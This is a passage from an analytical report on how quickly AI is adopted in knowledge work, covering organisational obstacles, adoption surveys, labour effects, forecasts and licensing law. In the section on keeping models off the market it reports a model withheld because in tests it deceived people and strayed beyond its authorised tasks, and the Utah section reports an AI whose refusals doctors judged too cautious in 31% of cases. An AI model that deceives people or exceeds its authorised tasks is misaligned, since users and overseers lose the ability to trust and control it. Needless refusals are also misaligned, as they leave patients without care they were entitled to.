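Adding an agent to an unchanged process often achieves little. A tax return might take three weeks, with four hours spent on the accountant's work and the rest on waiting for the client's documents and a partner's signature. If an agent does the accountant's work in ten minutes, the firm saves some labour but the client still waits almost three weeks. To serve clients faster, the firm would have to change how it collects documents and decide which returns a partner needs to sign. Such changes stall because they affect several departments and nobody is in charge of the whole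 process.

Staff then have to learn what to delegate and how to check the results, which takes time before it saves any. They also need reason to trust the agent. As explained in the section on reliability, it takes about 300 successes in a row to be confident of a 99% success rate. A large firm might collect that evidence in a week, but a small one that handles 20 returns of a particular kind each year would need 15 years.

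Finally, a manager has to decide how to use the time saved. If ten accountants each save 5% of their week, the firm has saved the equivalent of half a job, but no single person is free to do other work. Firms that dislike layoffs wait for people to leave. In the earlier tax example, the firm needed only a quarter as many accountant hours. If 10% of its accountants left each year and it replaced none of them, it would take 13 years to shrink that far. The agent would have been preparing most of the returns long before then, so this step delays the effect on jobs more than it delays the deployment date.

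A firm has to get through all six steps, so modest obstacles add up. If it had an 80% chance of completing each step within a year, independently of the others, its chance of completing all six would be 26%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a country can have many AI trials and few businesses that have changed.

Economists describe the individual worker's decision more simply. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, assume that a worker uses AI for a task when the gain in productivity exceeds that worker's cost of adopting it:

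cost of adopting = barrier for the task + barrier for the worker + everything else

AI is harder to use for tasks that involve confidential data and for workers with weak computer skills. The workers who use it for a given task are those for whom the gain outweighs the difficulty. A better model increases the gain, but it doesn't remove these barriers.

Their survey data fit this account. Clerical and administrative workers use AI less than researchers had predicted from the content of their work, perhaps because of privacy rules and limited technology skills. Use is higher than predicted in jobs with a lot of autonomy, where fewer people can block it. Experienced users also apply AI to more of their tasks. Bick and colleagues suggest that learning the technology takes a one-time effort, after which workers can find further uses for it with little extra effort. If so, workers should keep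 using AI for more tasks even if the models stop improving.

### Electric motors, personal computers and the J-curve

The economist Paul David described the best-known precedent in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a nineteenth-century factory, one large steam engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. When electricity arrived, many owners replaced the engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. The big gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, build lighter single-storey factories and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

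Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882. In 1899, electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took about two more decades to provide half. Manufacturing productivity surged only in the 1920s, some forty years after the first power stations.

An accounting firm that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else resembles the factory with one big motor. But the factory owners' buildings and shafts were expensive and still worked, so it often made sense to wait until they wore out. The firm doesn't have that reason to wait, because most of its equipment is software, which it can replace without demolishing anything. Its closest equivalent to the shafts is probably an old client database that every other program depends on.

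Personal computers are a closer match because they changed the same kind of work. IBM launched its PC in 1981. According to official US surveys, about a quarter of workers used a computer at work in 1984, a little under half in 1993 and just over half in the early 2000s, about 20 years after the launch. US productivity growth didn't pick up until the mid-1990s.

Generative AI has moved much faster through the first part of this process. Bick and colleagues found that 45% of American workers used it for their jobs in May 2026, three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT. Computers took about twelve years from the launch of the IBM PC to reach a similar share. AI spread faster partly because it runs on computers that firms already own and many people can use it for free. The 45% also includes workers who ask a chatbot one question a week. The speed of this first step is therefore weak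 evidence about how quickly firms will redesign their work.

People often confuse the productivity J-curve with slow adoption. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson pointed out that official statistics miss much of what firms produce while they reorganise. Suppose a firm assigns ten of its 100 employees to redesign its work for a year. It sells 10% less with the same staff, and its accounts don't record the redesign as output, so its measured productivity falls by 10%. If the redesign then lets all 100 employees produce 20% more than they originally did, measured productivity rises from 90% to 120% of its original level, an increase of a third. On a chart, the line dips and then climbs like a letter J.

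A Gulf Times column predicts the same J-curve for AI. If that is right, firms could be reorganising even while their productivity figures stay flat. But a J-curve requires heavy spending on reorganisation, and most firms don't seem to have started. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on productivity or employment at their firm over the previous three years. A firm in the middle of a costly reorganisation would more likely have reported a fall in productivity.

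### How far AI had spread by late 2026

Estimates of adoption range from a quarter to more than three-quarters, depending on who was asked and about what.

| What the figure measures | Share | When |
|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI in any business function | 24.6% | Early October 2026 |
| US firms with at least 250 employees using AI | 40.7% | Six-survey average to early October 2026 |
| US workers using generative AI for their job | 45% | May 2026 |
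| Firms in four countries using AI, according to their executives | 69% | Published in February 2026 |
| US labour force employed by firms that have adopted AI | 78% | Published in April 2026 |
| US working hours saved by generative AI | 2.2% | First quarter of 2026 |

The first figure comes from a Census Bureau survey, quoted by the consultancy Kent Applied in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the programmer Willison (2026) calculated the figure for large firms from the same survey. TechInformed reports the Atlanta Fed's 78% figure in an article about why the estimates differ.

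Much of the gap between the share of workers who use AI and the share of firms that do arises because most firms are tiny and large ones use AI more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of US firms used AI around the end of 2025, but that those firms employed 32% of workers. The survey question's wording also affects the result. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services, and only about 10% said yes. When it asked about any business function instead, about 18% did. Part of the gap also comes from employees using AI without their employer's knowledge.

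Use is growing quickly under the new wording. The share of firms using AI was 17.3% in early November 2025 and rose by about seven percentage points in less than eleven months. If the odds that a firm uses AI kept growing at that pace, half of American firms would use it by around the end of 2028. Desk-based industries are well ahead of the rest. In May 2026, the rate was 39.7% in the information sector, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and around 14% in retail, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*.

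Most of this use is shallow. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of firms with AI used it in no more than three business functions, most often sales and marketing. Bick and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked workers about the ten most important tasks in their occupation. In more than four out of five occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI. But the highest rate for any single task was 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information, so even there many people who do the task don't use AI for it.

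Bick and colleagues also give a formula for the effect of all this on the economy:

gain in output = sum over all tasks of (task's share of work × share of workers using AI for it × productivity gain for those who do)

If preparing tax returns were 30% of accountants' work, and half of accountants used AI that made them 40% more productive at that task, accountants' total output would rise by 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 6%. A better model would raise the 40%. But the accountants who don't use AI could double the gain by adopting the model their colleagues already have.

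The most useful single measure is probably the time AI saves. Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, estimate that these savings rose from 1.6% of all working hours in early 2025 to 2.2% a year later. These are workers' own estimates, and people may be poor judges of how long a task would have taken without help. The figure is also much too small to show the shape of the trend. For AI to save half of all knowledge-work hours, it would have to save about a quarter of all working hours. Savings would reach that level in 2034 if they kept growing by a third each year, but not until the early 2070s if they kept growing by half a percentage point each year.

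Revenue is a useful check because customers don't exaggerate what they pay. By OpenAI's own account, its annualised revenue rose from about $6 billion at the end of 2024 to more than $20 billion at the end of 2025, and it has grown since. That growth is a clear sign that AI is spreading, but the level is harder to interpret. If 80 million American knowledge workers earned $80,000 each, their pay would total $6.4 trillion, and $20 billion is 0.3% of that. But in the tax example, $5 of AI replaced $200 of labour, so a little revenue can represent a lot of work. The comparison is also inexact because much of OpenAI's revenue comes from consumers and from other countries.

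### Jobs and wages

Few employers report any change in employment because of AI. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) compares two rounds of answers to a Census Bureau question about the previous six months. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.6% of firms reported that AI had reduced their employment and 2.8% that it had increased it. Two years later, after a large rise in AI use, the figures were 2.0% and 2.3%, and 95.7% reported no change. The answers could miss a firm that hired fewer graduates than it otherwise would have, since its manager might not attribute that to AI. The percentages also give a bank with 100,000 employees the same weight as a corner shop.

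Payroll data give more reason for concern about young workers. In the United States, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other workers after generative AI became widespread. Older workers in the same occupations saw little effect, and wages didn't fall. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research.

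Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots reported saving about 3% of their time, but the effects on earnings and hours were within a percent or two of zero. Humlum and Vestergaard later examined whether AI had caused the decline in early-career jobs seen in America. They found a decline in Denmark too, but it was not strongly linked to whether the employer had adopted generative AI.

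The Danish comparison counts against the simplest explanation, that firms bought AI and stopped hiring juniors. Another change that affected the same occupations at the same time, such as weaker demand for software developers, could have caused the decline in both countries. But the comparison is not conclusive. A firm might cut junior hiring because it expects AI to do the work soon, or because its clients now use AI instead of paying the firm, and neither would produce a difference between firms that have adopted AI and firms that haven't.

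In the 2026 Census data, Bonney and colleagues found that employment tended to fall at firms that had put AI into their business functions and invested in changing their operations. Once they accounted for this, workers' own use of AI was not associated with lower employment. This is what we would expect from the six steps, because giving an accountant a chatbot doesn't change the job, but redesigning the process may remove the need for an accountant. Struggling firms might also turn to AI because they are already cutting costs, but this is less likely to be the whole explanation because firms that used AI more broadly tended to perform better.

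Executives expect the effects to remain small. Those surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues predicted that over the next three years AI would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7%. These executives used AI for an average of only an hour and a half a week, so they may not be the best judges of what it can do.

### What economists expect if AI advances rapidly

Karger and colleagues asked what would happen to the economy if AI became extremely capable. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. In their "rapid" scenario, by 2030 AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do. The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average.

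Even in that scenario, the median economist expected the US economy to grow by only 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, compared with 2.5% on current expectations. Superforecasters expected 4.0% and the AI specialists 5.3%. Karger and colleagues summarise the experts' view as around 4%. The economists also expected labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed about half of the fall, around ten million jobs, to AI.

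The Forecasting Research Institute calculates that an extra percentage point of growth would make the economy 25% larger by 2050. The economists gave several reasons for not expecting more, including ageing populations and shortages of power and chips. They also pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity.

Their forecasts of AI use are more relevant to the deployment date. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected generative AI to assist with 24% of all working hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050. Knowledge work is only about half of employment, so these figures imply less delay than the 62% might suggest, coming twenty years after AI surpassed people. If nearly all the assisted hours in 2030 were in knowledge work, AI would be helping with almost half of that work in the same year that it became capable of doing it. This isn't a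 forecast of deployment in 2030, because helping with work is much less than doing it, but it suggests that the economists' view of office work is less conservative than their growth forecasts.

Karger and colleagues also asked why forecasters disagree. They split the variance of the pooled forecasts with a standard identity:

total variance = average variance within scenarios + variance between scenario averages

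They then divided each part into people's own uncertainty and disagreement between people. For labour force participation in 2050, economists' disagreement about what would happen within a given scenario accounted for 39.7% of the total variance, and disagreement about which scenario would occur for 0.2%. The rest was almost entirely each economist's own uncertainty. The economists did disagree about how fast AI would advance, with the middle half of them giving the slow scenario anything from a 17% to a 60% chance. But this hardly affected their economic forecasts, which differed mainly because they disagreed about the effects of capable AI. The economist Tom Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion in 2025.

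Disagreement about capability looks unimportant in this study partly because few of the participants think capability would change the economy very much. Suppose one economist gives the rapid scenario a 5% chance and another gives it 25%. If both think rapid progress would add one percentage point to growth, their overall forecasts differ by only 0.2 points. The difference would be three points if both expected rapid progress to add 15 points. Some people at AI companies do expect a large effect, and Cunningham may be right about the argument between them and economists.

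The participants probably underestimated the technology. They gave substantial weight to a "slow" scenario in which, by 2030, AI could handle only half the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. By November 2026, models could finish software tasks that take a person a week. But better information about AI might not have changed the participants' economic forecasts much. When LEAP's panel answered similar questions in February 2026, it gave rapid progress a higher probability but made similar economic forecasts.

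### Whether people or machines set the pace

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow adoption in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal, but through people and institutions. They separate inventing a method, building it into useful products and getting organisations to adopt those products. AI companies can speed up invention enormously, but adoption depends on how fast people change their habits and rules. They argue that adoption can lag by decades in safety-critical fields.

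Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They now stress that AI is transformative and will probably keep improving quickly, but still expect human and organisational change to limit the speed of its effects. They also criticise people who identify an obstacle without asking whether it can be reduced. If clinical trials hold up new drugs, for example, people should ask whether trials could be faster. The position is therefore more flexible than its critics sometimes assume, because it treats the delay as something people can shorten rather than as a fixed number of decades.

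The main reply is that AI can help install itself, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign the factory. A sufficiently capable agent could do much of what the accounting firm needs. It could interview the staff, read ten years of email and write down the procedures. It could use the old database through its screens, so nobody would have to build a connection first. Staff would need less training because they could give it instructions in ordinary English. The firm could also come to trust it sooner by having it redo last year's returns, a test that would take a weekend if the firm had 2,000 of them on file.

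An agent can't approve its own access or decide which accountants to let go. These decisions don't take long in a firm that wants to make them, but a reluctant firm can put them off for years. The law also limits what a firm may delegate.

Installing AI is the kind of open-ended work that AI currently does worst. Kapoor and colleagues describe a "growing chasm" between performance on tasks that are easy to verify and tasks that aren't, and report that expert reviewers rejected research papers written by leading agents. Installation can require persuading several departments to change a process, and success at that is at least as hard to verify as the quality of a research paper.

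This objection weakens as AI approaches AGI as defined here. Management consultants, systems engineers and corporate trainers, who help organisations adopt technology, are knowledge workers, so an AI that could do most knowledge work better than most people could presumably do most of their work too. No earlier technology could do the work of adopting it, so the history of slow adoption is a better guide to today's systems than to AGI.

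Competition could also make reluctant firms less important. New firms can organise themselves around AI from the start, with few staff and low prices, and take clients from firms that don't change. How fast this happens depends on how often clients switch. If clients change accountants every ten years on average, about a tenth of them are available each year. Even if AI-first firms won and kept every one, they would need six or seven years to get half the market. If low prices persuaded a fifth of the remaining clients to move each year, they would need about three. Electricity spread in a similar way, because it was easiest to use in newly built factories, and that took decades. Accounting start-ups could spread faster because they don't need to build factories.

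These considerations suggest a gap of perhaps five to ten years between AI being able to do most knowledge work and AI doing half of it, if law and computing power allow. That is shorter than the gap for personal computers, mainly because AI can do part of the installation and firms are already getting used to it. This estimate is a judgement, and a gap of two or three years would not be very surprising if competition were fierce.

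Several kinds of evidence would help decide between the two views. If agents are becoming able to install themselves, the time between a firm buying one and relying on it should fall with each generation of models, even at firms with old software and no consultants. If AI-first firms are going to replace slow ones, young firms should be gaining customers quickly with unusually few staff. Yotzov and colleagues found that younger firms use AI more, but this was also true of many earlier technologies. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (Grundy and Breaux, 2026) reports that the Census Bureau has begun asking firms about training, workflow changes and their reasons for not using AI. Answers collected over time should show which of the six steps delays firms most.

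The time saved by AI may provide the earliest evidence of whether capable AI removes organisational obstacles by itself. At its recent rate of growth, the time saved would reach just under 4% of American working hours in early 2028. By then, if METR's trend continues, agents would be able to complete software tasks that take a person several months. If the time saved were only around 4%, it would be hard to argue that capable AI removes the obstacles by itself. If it were above 10%, it would be hard to argue that organisations were adapting at their usual pace.

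## Law, licensing and safety checks before release

In most American states, people don't need a professional licence to prepare tax returns for pay, so an accounting firm may hand nearly all of that work to an AI agent as long as someone at the firm signs the return. But only a licensed accountant may sign an auditor's report, so an AI system couldn't sign one even if it audited companies better than any accountant. The law can therefore delay AI in one part of a job without affecting the rest.

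### How rules cause delay

| Kind of rule | How it slows AI | Where it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Licence reserved for people | AI can help, but can't take over until officials change or waive the law | Doctors, pharmacists, lawyers, auditors, engineers who approve plans, state-school teachers |
| Approval before use | The developer has to collect evidence, then wait for a decision | Medical imaging and diagnosis |
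| Liability | Courts and insurers want a person to answer for mistakes, so someone keeps checking | Medicine, law, auditing, engineering |
| Duty of human oversight | A person has to be able to review or overrule the AI's decision | Hiring, lending, school and university admissions |
| Outright ban | Nobody may use AI for the purpose until the ban ends | Pupils' use of AI in some schools; reading employees' emotions in the EU |
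| Limit on releasing a model | Customers can't get the model at all | Every occupation |

Software development, marketing, graphic design, management consulting, customer support and bookkeeping are largely free of the first five. A firm that uses AI for this work must comply with its contracts and privacy law, but it needs no licence or permission.

Many licensed jobs are also more open to AI than they look, because the law often requires a licence only for a single act, such as prescribing or signing. A civil engineer has to take responsibility for a bridge's plans and seal them, but software may do the calculations and draw the plans.

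Most of these rules add to the delay before AI is deployed, without affecting when it becomes capable of the work. How much they add depends on whether they require only evidence, or require a person to be involved however good the evidence is.

### Prescriptions in Utah

American state and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals, as ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) explains. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in May 2024, can adjust how a state rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

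Doctronic used this route in January 2026 to offer renewals of existing prescriptions. Its chatbot checks for side effects and drug interactions, then either recommends a renewal or passes the patient to a doctor. It can renew prescriptions for 191 common drugs. Under the plan described in Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a doctor would check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. The system would then work alone, and a doctor would check a random tenth of its renewals.

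Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that after seven months, every renewal still needed a doctor's approval. In the first five months, doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. After a second doctor reviewed the disputed cases, 97% of the recommended renewals had the approval of at least one doctor. Doctors considered 31% of the AI's refusals too cautious. These results are encouraging, but the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors and the sample was small.

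Nolla Health's pilot, which began in October, goes further because its AI issues new prescriptions. The prescriptions cost patients from $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). The AI can prescribe only creams and other topical treatments from a pre-approved list, and only to adults whose acne isn't severe. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before the patient gets it. For the next 500, the AI prescribes alone and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. After that, a doctor reviews a weekly sample. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

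The number of cases limits what these stages can prove. At 95% confidence, a perfect record with 100 patients would still be compatible with serious mistakes in up to 3% of cases, and a perfect record with 500 with serious mistakes in up to about one case in 170. That rate may be acceptable for acne cream but would be far too high for a blood thinner, so riskier drugs will need bigger trials.

The waiver also leaves much of the law in place. Utah's agreement with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids the company to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm. A state also can't waive federal law, and Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether the system is a medical device that needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). This may not matter much for now, since the FDA has signalled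 that it doesn't plan to intervene in Doctronic's programme, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but a later administration could take a different view.

Doctors objected more strongly. Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot, and the board's head said members had learned of the pilot from the news. The state refused in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) because a doctor was still approving each renewal. The board can only advise the state. If it could have vetoed the pilot, there might have been no data on whether its members' concerns were justified.

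The first AI-written renewal came about 20 months after Utah created the office. Officials can evidently relax a century-old licensing rule quickly when they want to, at least for a narrow task and a limited time.

### Radiology after ten years of predictions

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. The FDA has since cleared more than 700 radiology models, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. Yet American hospitals offered a record 1,208 radiology training positions in 2025. According to Fortune (2026), radiologist openings numbered about 4,333 in March 2026 and took an average of 130 days to fill. Average pay had reached $571,000, up 9% in a year.

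The law is one reason for the delay before deployment. The FDA requires much less of AI tools that assist a doctor than of those that work alone. The developer of an assistive tool has to show that it performs as well as products already on sale. A tool that works alone also has to detect scans it can't handle, such as blurred ones, and reject them. Even after a tool is approved, a hospital needs insurance to use it, and many malpractice policies now exclude diagnoses that no doctor has reviewed.

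Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said in 2026 that AI could replace “a great deal” of radiologists if the rules allowed it. Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, called this unrealistic, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*.

Adoption of the permitted tools gives some idea of who is right. About half of American radiologists use AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, although the law allows all of them to use it as an assistant. If law were the only serious obstacle, nearly all of them would be using it by now. Works in Progress describes some other obstacles. Most models look for one condition in one kind of scan, and their accuracy can drop by up to 20 percentage points at a hospital that didn't supply their training data. In a 2012 study, radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting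 images, although the total included teaching, meals and procedures that many radiologists don't perform. Brunner seems closer to the truth about the tools of the past decade. But the rules also make those tools less valuable, because software that reads a scan in a second saves little time if a doctor has to read the scan too.

Collecting the evidence for a regulator takes longer than getting its permission. *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*, an analysis by the consultancy Innolitics, reports median times of 29 and 170.5 days for two kinds of application, though the FDA's route for new types of device can take more than a year. In September 2026 the German company Vara received European certification for software that can report clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist. AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage* reports that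 the application drew on seven years of monitoring in real use, and Vara says the whole effort took ten years.

The potential saving is large. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* reports that European programmes have two people read each mammogram, and that Vara says about 97% are normal. The share that the software can confidently call normal will be smaller.

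An earlier generation of mammography software shows why regulators ask for so much. The FDA approved it in 1998 after promising trials, and the US government paid radiologists $7 extra per mammogram to use it. By 2010 they were using it for about 74% of mammograms. But a study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics found that the clinics with the software performed 20% more biopsies and detected no more cancer. The government stopped paying extra in 2018. Requiring tests in ordinary clinics first would have delayed the software by several years and spared many women an unnecessary biopsy.

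### Driverless cars

Self-driving cars are the clearest case of a machine that worked years before most places allowed it, though driving isn't knowledge work. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, began running cars with nobody in the driver's seat on public roads in Arizona in November 2017. It opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. In August 2023 California allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

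Three years seems a fairer estimate of Waymo's regulatory delay than the roughly five that Astral Codex Ten gives. Five years and nine months passed between the first empty car and the San Francisco permit, but Waymo spent half of that time in Arizona, where the law put few obstacles in its way and it was still improving its cars and deciding how far to trust them. The years after Phoenix are a better measure of the legal delay, though even they include the work of adapting to a harder city.

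California gave the same permission to Waymo's rival Cruise on the same day. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged an injured pedestrian about six metres, and the state suspended the company's permits within weeks, partly because it believed Cruise had withheld information about the crash. The permit system let California stop Cruise while Waymo kept operating, which would have been harder under a total ban or with no rules.

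### Legal advice and court filings

Every American state reserves the practice of law for licensed lawyers. States define it differently, but publishing general information about eviction is usually allowed, while telling a particular tenant how to fight their eviction may count as legal advice. An AI company that sells that kind of help directly to the public therefore takes a legal risk, however good the advice is.

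The rule leaves two large openings for AI. People who represent themselves can ask a chatbot what to write, and lawyers may use AI for research and drafting as long as they take responsibility for the result.

Courts have enforced that responsibility. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a filing that cited six cases ChatGPT had invented. Judges have since found similar errors in hundreds of filings. The fines are usually small compared with the damage to a lawyer's reputation, and neither is smaller because the AI rarely makes mistakes. A careful lawyer will therefore keep reading the cited cases even when AI gets nearly all of them right.

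Having a person check AI's work limits how much labour it can save, but the saving can still be large. Suppose a brief takes a lawyer 20 hours to research and write, and checking an AI's version takes six. AI then saves 70% of the work, and a better model saves more only if it makes the checking quicker. AI does most of this job if one counts hours, but a count of jobs would still class it as done by a person.

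Some states have loosened their rules. Arizona has allowed people who aren't lawyers to own law firms since 2021, and Utah's supreme court opened a programme of waivers for legal services in 2020. These changes make it easier to build a firm around AI, though a licensed lawyer usually still has to answer for the advice. A reasonable argument for that requirement is that a client who can't judge legal advice may discover it was wrong only after losing a home or a right to appeal, when compensation may be little help.

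### Hiring, lending and schools

The European Union's AI Act regulates uses of AI rather than professions. *EU AI Omnibus*, by itcko, lists recruitment, employee evaluation and access to education among the Act's "high-risk" uses, which also include judging creditworthiness. Companies that build such systems must manage the risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. An accounting firm would come under these rules if it used AI to rank job applicants, but not if it used AI to prepare accounts.

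The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. It came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the EU postponed the rules partly because it wanted technical standards to be ready before companies had to comply. The postponement gives employers and banks another 16 months without these duties, although a cautious bank may wait for the standards before buying anything.

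Colorado also retreated from a broad law on high-risk AI that it passed in 2024. It first delayed the law's start from February to June 2026 (Lowenstein Sandler), then replaced the law in May 2026, before it had taken effect. The new version drops the requirement to assess an AI system's impact (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). It keeps duties of notice, record-keeping and human review (Constangy, *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*). Proskauer advises that these duties cover decisions about hiring, promotion, pay and performance. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026).

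The federal government has pushed states to regulate AI less, through an executive order in December 2025 and a White House proposal in March 2026. But as of June, neither Congress nor a court had overridden state AI laws, according to GLACIS (2026). Older federal laws also still apply. For example, a lender must give reasons for refusing a loan, whether a person or a program made the decision.

The time a human-review rule adds depends heavily on which cases a person must review. If a firm gets 500 applications for a job and a proper review takes three minutes, reviewing all of them takes 25 hours, so AI saves very little time. If a person reviews only the 5% of applicants who appeal, the reviews take about an hour and a quarter.

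Having a reviewer doesn't guarantee good decisions either. Works in Progress describes a 2004 trial in which specialists who saw a computer's prompts found barely half of the cancers in a set of mammograms, while a separate group without the prompts found 68%. Many in the first group seem to have assumed that an image without a prompt showed no cancer. A recruiter who sees a confident ranking of candidates could easily defer to the computer in the same way.

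Schools have restricted AI more than employers have. In September 2026 New York City announced a ban on generative AI for elementary and middle school pupils, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all its students, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* These rules concern learning rather than employment, but they protect part of teachers' work by keeping AI tutors out of some classrooms. They don't stop teachers from using AI to plan lessons.

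### Keeping a model off the market

A limit on release could affect all knowledge work at once. So far, developers have mostly imposed such limits on themselves. In September 2026 Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It reportedly deceived people more and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

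OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so customers waited only weeks and avoided a model that might have exceeded its instructions while it had access to their files. For an accounting firm, that was probably worth the wait, since it could hardly have run the same tests itself.

Governments may impose longer delays. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2028, a 50% chance by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2034. Forecasters who expected later dates argued that governments usually regulate how people use a technology, and that companies' own restraint makes state action less necessary. Two days after the survey closed in June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to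 Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count toward the forecast because both models had already been released, but it shows how quickly a government can cut off customers, including firms that have rebuilt their work around a model.

All of these measures leave developers free to keep improving their models in private. In a lawsuit filed in San Francisco on 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. The non-profits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

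Such a court order would delay the capability date itself. It seems unlikely, because a judge would have to stretch a consumer-protection law to cover a whole field of research, and the companies would appeal. An order also wouldn't bind developers in China. But if the companies' warnings are even roughly right, the benefits of a delay of a year or two could far outweigh the harm from slower work in fields such as accounting.

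### Whether law explains the longest delays

Scott Alexander thinks there is a 50% chance that the diffusion gap will last less than ten years, and that if it lasts longer, regulation will almost certainly be the reason. The claim is testable because the gap ends once AI does half of knowledge-work jobs, and AI can reach that share without entering every profession.

Suppose the law closes a share *s* of knowledge work to AI completely. AI then has to do a share 0.5/(1 − *s*) of the remaining work to reach half of the total. If its share of that remaining work follows the usual S-shaped curve (a logistic curve), and takes *T* years to go from 10% to 90%, the law adds

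delay = *T* × ln(0.5/(0.5 − *s*)) / ln 81

The 81 appears because going from 10% to 90% multiplies the odds by 81. The table uses 15 years for *T*, which roughly fits the previous section's estimate of five to ten years before AI does half of knowledge work.

| Share of knowledge work closed to AI | Share of the rest that AI must do | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56% | 9 months |
| 25% | 67% | 2.4 years |
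| 40% | 83% | 5.5 years |
| 45% | 91% | 7.9 years |
| 50% | 100% | AI never gets there |

The United States has a little over 20 million healthcare practitioners, lawyers, legal staff, and education and library workers, or about a quarter of its 80 million knowledge workers. That suggests a delay of two or three years, which is probably too high because many of those 20 million do hands-on work that doesn't count as knowledge work, and because AI can legally write a doctor's notes or a lawyer's first draft.

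Alexander's claim therefore looks too strong for knowledge work as a whole. Professional licences alone probably can't keep AI below half of this work for more than ten years unless adoption elsewhere is already slow, in which case organisations are also part of the cause. The claim would hold if legislators extended human-approval rules to ordinary office work, bringing the share legally closed to AI close to half. They might do so if unemployment rose quickly. The claim also holds for particular acts, such as signing an audit report, that the law may require a person to perform for decades.

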